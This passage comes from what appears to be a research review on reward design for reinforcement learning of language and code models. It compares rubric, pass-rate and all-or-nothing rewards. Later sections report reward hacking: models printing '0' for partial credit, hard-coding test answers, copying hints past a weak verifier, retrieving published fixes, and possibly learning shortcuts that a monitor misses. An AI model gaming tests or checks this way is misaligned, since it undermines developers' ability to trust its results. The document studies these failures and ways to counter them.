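*Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from training two models on 2,000 physics problems with images. The simpler reward covered format and correctness, and gave half credit for partly correct answers. The rubric reward gave correctness a weight of 0.50 and added credit for the right physical principle (0.15), the right unit (0.10), the reasoning (0.15) and the format (0.08).

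A judge that had no part in training graded the test answers. The table shows average accuracy over three runs, in percent.

| Model | Before training | Format and correctness | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 4.7 | 18.3 | 17.8 |
| Molmo2-O 7B | 5.7 | 8.5 | 4.9 |

Results varied widely across the Molmo runs that used the rubric (standard deviation 4.3 points), so the rubric may not be harmful there. But it clearly didn't help, even though it gave a signal in far more groups. Correctness varied within only 28% of Molmo's groups and 39% of Gemma's, while the full rubric gave a signal in 89% and 95%, respectively.

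The extra signal raised Molmo's average score for correct units from 0.70 to 0.86 among well-formatted answers during training, and its score for the right principle from 0.80 to 0.90, but correctness stayed near 0.06. Units and principles were easy to get right and only weakly related to a correct answer, so rewarding them worked much like the format bonus discussed earlier.

The physics rubric gave this credit to both right and wrong answers, whereas Yu and colleagues' gate withheld it from answers that failed an essential item. That difference could explain why only one of the two rubrics improved accuracy, but the models and tasks also differ. Testing the explanation would require adding the gate to the physics rubric.

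Other comparisons favour rubrics over answer-only rewards. *V-Rubrics* (2026) reports a rise from 59.35 to 61.88 on its knowledge benchmarks, and *AutoRubric* (2025) and *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) also report gains. But the rubrics in these papers assess the reasoning, so the gains may not come only from scoring the finished answer more finely.

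A rubric can also include the correctness check as one of its items. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained models on medical research questions whose answers are yes, no or maybe, and wrote the correct answer into one of six criteria. Under ordinary rubric training with GRPO, accuracy rose from 52.6% to 72.4% for one model and from 48.0% to 51.6% for another. Without a run that rewarded only the correct yes, no or maybe answer, we can't tell whether the other five criteria contributed.

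### When another rubric grades the test

For open-ended answers, the evidence that rubric training works usually comes from a test that is also scored against a rubric. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, but GPT-4o-mini applied them, and it had also been the judge in training. If that judge accepts a passing mention as a full explanation, the policy can learn to make passing mentions, and its test score will rise too. Using a different judge for the test removes this shared error, but both scores still favour answers that cover more points, because both rubrics are lists of points to cover.

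Attempts to improve the scoring formula have the same limit. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Shahriari, Som and Song, 2026) replaces fixed points with a statistical model that estimates how difficult each criterion is and how well it distinguishes good answers from poor ones. Across four datasets, this method scored 1.7 points higher on average than summing fixed points. But the evaluation also scored answers against criteria, so the result shows that the policy met more criteria but doesn't show whether people would find its answers more useful.

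The checklist results also depend on the kind of test. On InFoBench, where a language model checks a list of requirements, the score rose by 6.0 points. On IFEval, where programs check the constraints, the score rose by 0.1 points under strict checking and by 2.3 points when the check ignored minor differences in presentation. The benchmarks contain different requests, so the type of grader may not fully explain the gap.

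Tests with an answer key can detect improvement that doesn't depend on a rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained separate medical and science policies with summed rubric rewards. It tested the medical policies on HealthBench and MedQA (multiple-choice exam questions) and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond.

| Model | HealthBench | MedQA | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 26.1 | 65.2 | 41.1 |
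| Qwen3-4B, after | 31.9 | 62.6 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 31.4 | 69.0 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 36.4 | 68.9 | 49.8 |

In science, rubric training also improved accuracy on questions with a fixed answer, as Gunjal and colleagues found on the same benchmark. In medicine, the rubric score rose by five or six points while exam accuracy stayed level or fell. Exams measure knowledge more than the quality of advice, so a flat score doesn't rule out better consultations, but it means the HealthBench gain has no independent support.

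Motwani and colleagues also tested their trained model with human readers, who preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. They trained it by comparing pairs of stories on one criterion at a time and adding new criteria during training, so this result doesn't support using the ordinary rubric score, which had levelled off in their experiments.

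## Measurements of where partly correct programs push the model

Pass rates give a signal on problems where a binary reward gives none, but in most of the controlled comparisons on programming, training on them didn't produce models that program better. Either the extra signal is weaker than it appears, or it pushes the model in an unhelpful direction. To find out which, researchers have to look at the scores within each group and at how a single update changes the policy.

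Li and colleagues first checked whether pass rates gave a finer signal than a binary score. If all the tests for a problem check much the same thing, a program tends to pass or fail them together, and the pass rate is almost binary. They examined the groups that their DeepSeek model produced while training on pass rates, excluding the zero-signal groups. Of the remaining groups, 77.5% contained three or more distinct scores, and 47.2% of the scores in them lay between 0 and 1. Since the signal was fine-grained, its direction is more likely to be the problem.

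### One small update at a time

To measure the direction, Li and colleagues took an early saved copy of the model from a pass-rate run and picked problems on which none of its 16 programs was a full pass. They then had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, attempt the same problems, and kept the 392 for which it found a program that passed every test. This program served as a reference, and the policy never trained on it. For each problem, the probe has three steps:

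1. Compute the GRPO advantages of the 16 failed programs from their pass rates.
2. Take one very small training step on this group alone.
3. Measure how much the step changed the log-probability (the logarithm of the probability) that the model gives to the reference program.

A positive change means that the update moved the policy towards a correct program. The changes clustered tightly around zero.

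For comparison, Li and colleagues added a rewritten version of the reference to each group and gave it a score of 1. The same small step then raised the reference's probability noticeably with either reward, which confirms that the probe can detect a useful update. But this test overstates the benefit of having a correct program in the group, because the added program is a close copy of the text whose probability they measured. A correct program that the policy wrote itself might have a much smaller effect.

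### Why the pushes cancel

For a small step of size η, the change in the reference's log-probability is approximately

η × (A₁k₁ + A₂k₂ + … + A₁₆k₁₆)

where Aᵢ is the advantage of program i and kᵢ is its alignment with the reference, meaning how far making program i more likely also makes the reference more likely. (In the notation used earlier for full passes and pass rates, kᵢ is a dot product of two gradients.) The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the sum is positive only if programs with higher scores also tend to have higher alignments.

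This example reuses the four programs that pass 0, 3, 5 and 9 of ten tests, with two alternative sets of invented values for their alignments.

| Tests passed | Advantage | Alignment, case 1 | Push | Alignment, case 2 | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.30 | 1 | −1.30 | 2 | −2.60 |
| 3 | −0.38 | 2 | −0.76 | 4 | −1.53 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 3 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 1.45 | 4 | 5.81 | 3 | 4.36 |
| Total | | | 4.44 | | 0.46 |

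In case 1, pass rate and alignment rise together, and the reference becomes clearly more likely. In case 2, the program that passes three tests is closest to the reference, and the total push is about a tenth as large as in case 1.

Li and colleagues also measured the effect of each program separately in 20 randomly chosen groups. In many of these groups, some programs raised the probability of the reference and others lowered it. They conclude that these conflicts cause the near-zero totals. But both cases in the table contain opposing effects, and only one has a small total. Opposing effects are normal even under a good reward, because GRPO always gives some programs in a group negative advantages, and discouraging any program that shares useful text with the reference makes the reference less likely. The small totals are more informative because they suggest that the pass rates of failed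 programs had little to do with how much reinforcing those programs would raise the probability of the reference.

### Fixable programs and dead ends

A program can pass more tests than another without being closer to a correct solution. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the task is to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the other numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by 12,345. For a grid containing 2, 3 and 4, the answers are 12, 8 and 6. One sampled program multiplied all the numbers together and then divided by each of them in turn. On a large grid the full product has so many digits that the program ran out of time, but it passed 84% of the tests. Passing the rest would take a different method, such as multiplying the product of everything before a number by the product of everything after it, and taking remainders along the way. Another program in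 the group was closer to the reference solution but passed fewer tests because of a fixable logical error. Training on pass rates made the slow program more likely and the program with the logical error less likely.

To see how common this is, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the reference and identify why it failed. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the reference and needed only a small repair. Harmful programs were those that used a different core algorithm, were too slow, or relied on shortcuts that happened to fit the tests. In 225 of the 392 tasks (57%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one. Both kinds appeared in 318 tasks, and in 116 of these (36.5%) the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one.

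The 57% is less serious than it sounds, because a group of 16 programs offers many chances for such a conflict. Suppose half the programs have positive advantages, and a group contains four helpful and four harmful programs whose scores are unrelated to whether they help or harm. A conflict would then occur about 93% of the time. It occurred in 71% of the 318 tasks with both kinds. This baseline is only rough, because Li and colleagues don't report how many programs of each kind a typical group contained. But in nearly two thirds of the mixed groups, the best helpful program passed at least as many tests as the best harmful one. Pass rate seems to be a weak guide to which programs are worth building on, but it doesn't seem to favor the harmful ones.

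The labels also depend on the judge and its instructions, which originally included each program's pass rate. When Li and colleagues left the pass rate out, the share of tasks with a conflict fell from 57% to 42%. When they told the judge to call a program harmful only on strong evidence, the share fell to 22%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the share was between 21.5% and 26.6%, whatever the instructions. The share of mixed groups in which the best harmful program came out ahead varied less, from 29% to 37% across all eight combinations of judge and instructions.

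Binary rewards can also discourage fixable programs. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) shows that penalising wrong answers under GRPO can lower the probability of correct ones, or leave it almost unchanged. According to *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), the harm grows when the wrong answers resemble the correct ones. Under a binary reward, however, this harm can occur only in groups that contain a full pass, and the full pass's large positive advantage counteracts it. The groups in Li and colleagues' probe contained no full pass.

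### How far to trust a one-step probe

A single update may not predict a whole training run. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared such probes with full runs on mathematics problems. Its reward scored separate steps of the reasoning, so the numbers don't transfer directly to pass rates. The part of the update that no score for whole answers could have produced pointed closely towards higher accuracy, with a cosine of 0.84 (1 would be exactly the same direction). Yet giving this reward a large weight left the model 12.4 points less accurate than training on final answers alone. The update still appeared to point almost exactly towards higher accuracy while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%.

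In a related test that also accounted for noise and the compute used, Singh and colleagues found that one-step measurements ranked several rewards correctly but overestimated the accuracy each would reach by one to two points. A good result on such a measurement is therefore weak evidence that a reward will work. Li and colleagues' poor result agrees with their finished runs.

A bigger weakness is that they used a single reference program for each problem. An update might move the policy towards a correct program with a different algorithm, and the probe would miss it. The labels have the same weakness because the judge looked for differences from that one reference. A program could count as harmful because its approach was unusual, even if the approach could have worked. Measuring several different correct programs for each problem would be a fairer test.

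### The weight of many easy tests

Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary*, look for the fault in the tests instead of the programs. Their starting point is a score in which each test has its own weight:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ

where s₁ to sₘ are the test results as before. With every weight equal to 1/m, this is the pass rate. Let ρⱼ be the share of programs in the group that pass test j. Averaging the score over the group replaces each sⱼ with ρⱼ, so the baseline that each program has to beat is

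mean score = w₁ρ₁ + w₂ρ₂ + … + wₘρₘ

If most tests are easy, the easy tests make up most of this sum. Suppose 95% of programs pass each of 100 easy tests and 20% pass each of ten hard ones. Programs then pass 97 tests on average, 95 of them easy.

Real test suites are often this lopsided. Wang and colleagues called a test easy if more than 80% of the programs written by the model Qwen3-8B passed it. For 53% of the problems in TACO, a large collection of programming problems, over 90% of the tests were easy before training. The figures for two other collections were 58% and 57%. Many tests of medium difficulty also became easy during training.

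Wang and colleagues conclude that a program beats the baseline mainly by passing more easy tests than average, so training neglects the hard ones. But a large share of the baseline doesn't by itself give a test much influence on the update. Without division by the standard deviation, which they also leave out, the advantage is the score minus the baseline:

A = w₁(s₁ − ρ₁) + w₂(s₂ − ρ₂) + … + wₘ(sₘ − ρₘ)

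A test drops out if every program passes it, because sⱼ and ρⱼ are then both 1, or if every program fails it. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) splits the advantage in a similar way, and its formula makes the average size of a test's contribution proportional to wⱼρⱼ(1 − ρⱼ). With equal weights, each easy test in the example counts for 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and each hard one for 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The 100 easy tests together count for 4.75 and the ten hard ones for 1.6. The easy tests therefore have about 75% of the total influence, less than their 98% share of the baseline. The remaining bias toward easy tests comes from those that a few programs still fail.

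### Correcting for difficulty and number

Wang and colleagues' method, VeRPO, changes the weights in two ways. It gives less weight to tests that more programs pass, and it divides each weight by the number of tests with a similar pass rate:

wⱼ = exp(−2ρⱼ) / N(ρⱼ)

N(ρⱼ) is a smoothed count of tests with pass rates close to ρⱼ. A test with the same pass rate adds 1, and a test with a very different pass rate adds almost nothing. The full formula also has a tiny constant in the denominator. VeRPO recalculates the weights for each group, so they change as the policy improves.

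In the example, the discount for difficulty alone gives each easy test a weight of 0.15 and each hard test a weight of 0.67. Each hard test counts for over four times as much as an easy one, but there are ten times as many easy tests. Dividing each weight by the number of tests in its group reduces the weights to 0.0015 and 0.067, so the easy tests total 0.15 and the hard tests 0.67.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two failed programs. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

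| Score | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weights for difficulty only | 13.5 | 10.8 |
| VeRPO weights | 0.13 | 0.41 |

Only VeRPO's weights put B ahead. It is less clear that B should be ahead, since it fails half of the tests that nearly every other program passes. The weights are based on the assumption that passing a test most programs fail is a sign of progress, but B could also be a badly broken program that handles one unusual case. The test results alone can't show which is true, just as they couldn't distinguish the slow grid program from the fixable one.

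VeRPO also adds an advantage from the binary reward, to keep training aimed at full correctness. This advantage contributes nothing in groups where no program passes every test, the same groups in which Li and colleagues found little movement towards a correct program.

### What each part of VeRPO adds

Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately by training Qwen3-8B with several rewards in a multi-turn setting, where the model gets up to four attempts at a problem and receives the test results after each one. The table shows pass@1 in percent on CodeElo, which uses problems from the contest site Codeforces, and on LiveCodeBench.

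| Reward | CodeElo | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 31.61 | 30.50 |
| Pass rate | 29.41 | 29.64 |
| Weights for difficulty only | 35.23 | 30.28 |
| VeRPO weights | 37.62 | 31.14 |
| Pass rate plus anchor | 35.75 | 32.00 |
| Weights for difficulty only, plus anchor | 35.11 | 30.57 |
| VeRPO weights plus anchor (full method) | 40.44 | 33.07 |

The raw pass rate did worse than the binary reward on both benchmarks, and the full method did best. Correcting for the number of similar tests helped with or without the anchor. Discounting easy tests without that correction did clearly better than the binary reward on CodeElo but slightly worse on LiveCodeBench.

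Partial credit accounts for only part of the 8.8-point gap between the full VeRPO method and the binary reward on CodeElo. When Wang and colleagues removed only the partial scores from VeRPO, the model still scored 34.68. This version also uses a binary reward, but it gives less credit for solutions that take more attempts and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Those changes account for about three of the 8.8 points, ignoring variation between training runs, which Wang and colleagues don't report. Compared with this stronger binary baseline, VeRPO's partial scores add 5.8 points, and raw pass rates add only 1.1.

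In the multi-turn setting, VeRPO's reward is both finer and more frequent than the binary baseline's. VeRPO scores the program from every turn and gives each turn its own advantage, while the baseline gives one verdict for the whole series of attempts. In the single-turn setting, where each rollout contains one program and gets one score, VeRPO's average gain over the binary reward across six benchmarks was 1.26 points, compared with 3.12 in the multi-turn setting. The single-turn figure is therefore the better estimate of what a finer final score contributes.

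### A small gain that recurs

In *DHRCL*, Wang, Li and Cheng (2026) retrained VeRPO as a baseline for their own method and found a single-turn gain of the same size. They used a different set of training problems and three model sizes, and ran each configuration three times. The table shows average pass@1 over six benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Binary | Pass rate | VeRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.1 | 43.6 | 44.5 |
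| Qwen3-8B | 47.9 | 48.4 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.7 | 55.1 | 55.9 |

VeRPO scored 1.2 to 1.4 points higher than the binary reward, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.2 or 0.3. This is the best evidence that reweighting helps when each rollout gets one score, because Wang, Li and Cheng had no reason to favor a rival method. The raw pass rate did no harm in this comparison and may have helped slightly.

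They also counted the groups whose scores were almost identical. With the 8-billion-parameter model, these made up 66% of groups under the binary reward, 43% under the pass rate and 25% under VeRPO. Having many more useful groups therefore improved the finished policy only modestly, but it did speed up training. The pass-rate run reached the binary run's final validation score in about 79% as many steps, and the VeRPO run reached it in about 66%.

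Another way to make the reward depend mainly on full correctness is to keep partial credit small. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave a reward of 1.1 to programs that passed every test, −0.1 to those that passed none, and a tenth of the pass rate to the rest. With a 32-billion-parameter model, this raised the LiveCodeBench score from 67.84 to 68.39. Partial credit had little room to help, because the model could already solve each training problem in at least about 20% of attempts. At that rate, all eight programs in a group fail only 17% of the time.

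### Can reweighting repair the pass rate?

Li and colleagues and *Beyond Binary* both conclude that the raw pass rate can mislead training, but they disagree about the remedy. Li and colleagues' reweighted pass rate brought no gain, but they set its weights once, before training, and didn't correct for the number of similar tests or add a binary anchor. Fixed weights can become outdated as the policy learns to pass more tests. The two results are compatible if the benefit comes from updating the weights, correcting for the number of similar tests or adding the anchor, rather than from the extra weight on hard tests itself.

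The advantage formula also limits what any reweighting can do. If every program in a group fails a test, that test contributes nothing to the advantage, whatever its weight. New weights can favour a fixable program over a dead end only if the fixable one passes some test that the other fails. In the grid example, extra weight on the largest inputs would help if the fixable program got some of those right, but would have no effect if both programs failed them all. Repeating Li and colleagues' probe on the same 392 tasks with VeRPO's weights would show whether the new weights turn updates towards correct programs. The final benchmark scores can't show this, because they also depend on groups that contain full passes.

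### Repairs to existing software

Xu and colleagues compared these rewards on agents that repair existing software, where an agent that changes nothing already has a high pass rate. When they scored a set of the agents' changes by raw pass rate, the average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for making progress. In groups from late in the pass-rate run, 58.3% of all positive advantage went to changes that left the pass rate unchanged. The agents learned to avoid breaking things more than to repair them, and training soon collapsed. Fixed weights for difficulty also led to a clear drop.

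Their own method, CodeLift, treats tests as one if exactly the same attempts in a group pass them, then gives more weight to tests that fewer distinct kinds of attempt pass. A task from the data library pandas shows why repeated tests matter. Three tests checked for the same kind of warning, and one test each checked two other behaviours. One attempt added the warnings but got the other two behaviours wrong, while another did the reverse. Both passed the remaining four tests, so the first attempt passed seven of nine and the second passed six. CodeLift reversed the order, scoring the first 0.375 and the second 0.625. VeRPO groups tests more loosely, combining those that the same number of programs pass, regardless of which ones, so it can treat two unrelated skills as one.

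The table shows pass@1 in percent on two benchmarks of real software problems. The harmonic-mean reward combines the pass rate on tests that failed at the start with the pass rate on tests that already passed, and is zero if the agent fixes nothing.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (Python) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.00 | 12.17 |
| Binary | 34.63 | 16.54 |
| Harmonic mean | 34.45 | 16.92 |
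| VeRPO, adapted | 34.45 | 19.50 |
| CodeLift, final score only | 35.83 | 19.88 |

Preventing the do-nothing strategy was enough to avoid collapse but not to beat the binary reward. The adapted VeRPO matched the binary reward on Verified and beat it by 3.0 points on Pro, where the repairs are more complex, but it also scored intermediate versions of the code. CodeLift's final-score version is a cleaner comparison because it scores only the final code, and it beat the binary reward by 1.2 points on Verified and 3.3 on Pro. The full CodeLift, which also scores intermediate versions, reached 38.30 on Verified and 20.16 on Pro. Xu and colleagues trained only once with each reward, so the smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

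## How models exploit partial and all-or-nothing test rewards

A policy can also raise its pass rate by learning tricks that satisfy some of the tests without getting closer to a correct program. The clearest example of something similar comes from *Agnostics*, a project that trains models to program in less common languages. Its reward is usually binary, but in the two Lua runs mentioned earlier, Qwen3-4B also received a reward of 0.2 for programs that ran but printed a wrong answer.

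During these runs, the average credit from the 0.2 level rose faster than the credit from full passes. The model often announced a "draft" answer and then wrote a program that ignored the problem, for example by always printing "0". The table shows pass@1 in percent on two sets of Lua problems, counting only full passes.

| Training reward | LiveCodeBench problems | Held-out Codeforces problems |
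|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 23.00 | 24.76 |
| With 0.2 level, first run | 18.57 | 13.33 |
| With 0.2 level, second run | 20.16 | 15.62 |

(The paper's text calls the comparison model the Fortran one, but its table lists the Lua model.)

Partial credit didn't stop the model from learning, since the untrained model scored only 11% on the LiveCodeBench problems. Some of the gap on that benchmark may be chance. Two other all-or-nothing runs with the same group size and temperature scored 19.87 and 21.58, so the second partial-credit run falls within the normal range. The gap on the Codeforces problems is much larger (9 to 11 points), although that set has only 105 problems and a single all-or-nothing score. The training problems also came from Codeforces, so the model may have kept its habit of writing drafts for similar problems.

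A little arithmetic shows why a model that can write real programs would print "0". The fixed string earns 0.2 on every problem. Suppose an honest attempt solves the problem with probability p and crashes with probability c. Its expected reward is

p + 0.2(1 − p − c) = 0.2 + 0.8p − 0.2c

which exceeds 0.2 only if p is greater than c/4. If 40% of honest attempts crash, the model does better by printing "0" on every problem that it solves less than 10% of the time.

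GRPO can favour the fixed string even when a group contains a correct program. Suppose that in a group of 32, the size *Agnostics* used, one program passes, 15 print "0" and 16 crash. With partial credit, the correct program gets an advantage of 4.72 and each program that prints "0" gets 0.40, for a combined 6.07. With the all-or-nothing reward, the correct program would get 5.57 and the other 31 would each get −0.18.

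The 0.2 level, though, rewards a program just for running, which a pass rate wouldn't do. Under a pass rate, a program that prints "0" earns credit only for tests whose answer is 0. *Agnostics* also tried giving credit to programs that passed only the public tests, which is closer to a pass rate, and found that models tended to hard-code the answers to those tests. The paper reports no scores for that variant.

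### Why developers chose all-or-nothing rewards

The *Agnostics* team rejected partial credit after trying it, while other developers have chosen all-or-nothing rewards for more general reasons. In 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues released DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter programming model trained on about 24,000 problems. A program earned a reward only if it passed all the sampled tests within a time limit. According to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, these were each problem's 15 hardest tests, judged by input length. Long inputs help expose slow programs, such as the brute-force one that passed 84% of its tests.

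Two reports on DeepCoder describe its all-or-nothing reward as a precaution against reward hacking. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B* says that partial rewards could lead to such hacking. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* says the strict reward prevents the model from printing memorised answers to public tests, or from handling simple edge cases without solving the main problem.

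The published results don't test this argument. DeepCoder scored 60.6% on LiveCodeBench, up from 53.0% for the model it started from, but neither model was trained with partial credit. Longer reasoning also accounts for much of the gain. Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview* lists a lower score for DeepCoder than for its starting model when both could write at most 16,000 tokens (45.6% against 50.2%), and a higher one only with higher limits.

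Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter agent that repairs existing software, was also trained with an all-or-nothing reward, but for a different reason: "to keep things simple". Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42% in 200 training steps. This shows that a binary reward can train a capable agent, but it doesn't show that partial credit would have done worse.

DeepSWE found that full passes could also mislead training. An agent sometimes makes a correct repair by chance without recognizing it, then edits unrelated files until it runs out of time. If the tests still pass, the reward reinforces the unrelated edits as well as the repair. DeepSWE therefore excluded attempts that hit a time, length or step limit, and reports that this prevented or delayed a collapse in training.

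### Shortcuts that satisfy some of the tests

The case for all-or-nothing rewards depends on which shortcuts earn credit. A shortcut that passes every test earns the full reward under either an all-or-nothing or a pass-rate scheme, but one that passes only some of the tests earns credit only under the pass-rate scheme.

Adding tests widens this difference. Suppose a problem has a yes-or-no answer, "no" is right for 80% of inputs, and a program always prints "no". If the test inputs are independent, the program passes all of 5 tests 33% of the time, all of 15 tests 3.5% of the time, and all of 100 tests almost never. Its chance of earning an all-or-nothing reward therefore falls as tests are added, but its average pass-rate reward stays at 0.8. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes training with an all-or-nothing reward on problems that have hundreds of tests on average. With that many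 tests, a constant answer would almost never earn the reward on a problem like this one.

Both kinds of shortcut have worked against real checkers. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) attacked their own checkers while building a benchmark of long programming tasks. One attack on an early checker passed 62 of 133 test cases without doing the intended work. It would have earned 0.47 from a pass-rate reward and 0 from a binary reward. Other attacks passed whole steps and would have earned full marks from either reward. Zeng and colleagues designed these attacks themselves, so they show what is possible but not how often a policy in training would find such tricks.

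Partial credit can also lead a policy to a complete shortcut in small steps. If a model can see ten test answers, each one it hard-codes raises its pass rate by 0.1. The binary reward gives no credit until it has hard-coded all ten, so training can't reinforce the earlier steps.

Partial credit rewards more kinds of shortcut, but it can push a model less strongly towards a complete shortcut, because honest attempts earn something too. The developers' reasoning leaves out this second effect. On a hard problem, a complete shortcut may be the only attempt in the group that passes every test. Suppose one of 16 programs uses such a shortcut and the others are honest attempts, five each with pass rates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. With binary scoring, the shortcut gets an advantage of 3.87 and every honest attempt gets −0.26. With pass rates, the shortcut gets 1.62 and the best honest attempts get 1.04.

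### Shortcuts that satisfy every test

A model can still exploit a binary reward if a shortcut passes the whole check. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built a simple example in which a model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt also contained a hint in which only the last two digits were correct, so the model could earn the full reward by copying the hint.

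A half-billion-parameter model was first fine-tuned on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but acceptable to the checker, and 40% would be rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

This is close to a worst case, because the model had seen as many accepted errors as correct answers before reinforcement learning began. A finer score wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the exploit depended on how much of the answer the checker covered. A pass rate over the last two digits would still give the copied hint full marks, while a binary check of every digit would give it zero.

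Moya and colleagues also derive when such errors spread, using an idealised form of training that follows the average binary reward in very small steps. Let G be the probability of a correct answer and H the probability of an accepted error. The expected reward is G + H, so it can rise while G falls. Accepted errors gain on correct answers at the rate

rate of change of log(H/G) = p(1 − p) × (L + qB)

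where p = G + H is the chance of acceptance and q = H/p is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. B is never negative, and measures how differently the model's parameters must change to favour errors rather than correct answers. L is positive if learning to avoid rejected answers also favours errors over correct ones, and negative if it favours correct answers. A larger share of errors increases qB, so hacking can feed its own growth. If L is sufficiently negative, correct answers gain ground instead.

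The share of accepted answers that were errors at the start had a large effect in the simulations. At 10%, both reward and correctness rose. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell. At 50%, it fell from the beginning.

A developer can't detect this decline from the reward alone. Moya and colleagues prove that, without other information about correctness, a developer can't tell from the prompts, answers and verdicts recorded in training whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. When they checked accepted answers independently and used the results to correct the updates, 97.2% of the trained model's answers were correct. Checking only a quarter of the accepted answers still gave 95.2%.

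Much larger models also find complete shortcuts without a hint. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) studies agents that repair real software and earn a binary reward from a test script. A monitor reviewed each attempt for suspicious behaviour, such as looking up the published repair. The table shows the percentage of attempts in each category after training with and without a penalty from the monitor, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench.

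| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a shortcut | 37.8 | 1.3 |
| Passed the tests and flagged | 28.6 | 0.6 |
| Passed the tests and not flagged | 40.2 | 60.5 |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8 | 61.1 |

Without the penalty, the agent took a suspected shortcut in more than a third of its attempts, and shortcuts accounted for about 42% of its passes. It also had a higher total pass rate than the penalised agent, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen the wrong agent. In the unpenalised run, the rate of unflagged passes dropped sharply late in training while the total pass rate stayed high.

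The 0.6% figure may be too low because it comes from the same monitor used for the training penalty, and an agent could learn shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect. The Qwen Team tried to limit this by reviewing new attempts throughout training and adding the shortcuts it found to the monitor's list.

Some suspicious behaviour was less successful than ordinary work. A separate analysis looked at attempts on training tasks after the team had closed several known loopholes. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution made up only 4.3% of the total, but 72.3% of them passed. Attempts that tailored the repair to visible tests made up 30%, and only 51.6% of them passed. These are correlations, and agents may take shortcuts more often on hard tasks. Still, a binary reward gives no credit to a repair that fits only the visible tests if other tests fail.

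An exploitable reward doesn't always lead to hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to induce hacking through reinforcement learning on programming tasks with deliberate weaknesses. Models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Training can reinforce a shortcut only after the policy has sampled it, and the same is true of a correct program. Moya and colleagues supplied both the examples and the hint, which helps explain why their model learned to hack so quickly.

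### The missing comparison

None of these studies holds the tests fixed, trains the same model with both rewards and measures how often each policy hacks. *Agnostics* comes closest, but its team inspected samples of the programs instead of reporting a hacking rate, and its partial credit didn't depend on the number of tests passed. The Qwen Team measured hacking rates carefully but used only a binary reward.

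In their controlled comparison, Li and colleagues measured full passes but not hacking, so a program that hard-coded some answers would count as a failure. Most of their pairs had nearly equal pass@1 scores, which suggests that partial shortcuts didn't reduce full passes much with those tests. The shortcuts could still have been common on problems that neither policy could solve, where they wouldn't have reduced full passes.

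Comparing the two rewards directly would require a method of detecting shortcuts that doesn't depend on either reward. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, uses tests the model never sees, language-model judges, checks for edits to test files, and human review. Researchers could apply these methods to policies trained with each reward, but they would need to count partial and complete shortcuts separately, since the two rewards may encourage different kinds. Until someone does this, the claim that partial credit causes more hacking rests on the argument about which shortcuts earn credit and on the *Agnostics* runs.

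### Tests that give trivial programs no credit

Developers can reduce unearned partial credit by changing what counts as one unit of success. One checker in *Multi-step SWE* tests software that computes web page layouts. Each element has several layout values, one of which is the same for most elements, so a program could usually get it right by always printing that common value. The checker therefore credits an element only if all its values are correct.

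To see the effect, take a page with 100 elements and four values each, and suppose the constant answer gets one value right on 80 elements. Counting values separately gives the program 80 out of 400, or 0.2. Counting elements gives it 0. An honest program that lays out 60 elements correctly would still earn 0.6 if the developer used the share of correct elements as the reward. (Zeng and colleagues themselves give each step of a task an all-or-nothing score.)

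The same rule could work for ordinary test suites. Suppose a problem has four requirements with five yes-or-no tests each, and half the answers are "no". A program that always prints "no" has an expected pass rate of 0.5. If a program earns credit for a requirement only by passing all five of its tests, the expected score of the program that always prints "no" falls to about 0.03, provided the answers are independent. A program that fully meets one requirement still scores at least 0.25.

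A developer can also choose tests that a trivial program fails. Another checker in *Multi-step SWE* tests an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Some of the test programs are supposed to stop with an error, so an interpreter that runs every program to completion can't pass. When a task asks an agent to extend existing software, the tests for the new requirements include cases that the old version fails, so an agent that changes nothing gets no reward, unlike the agents that Xu and colleagues trained on raw pass rates.

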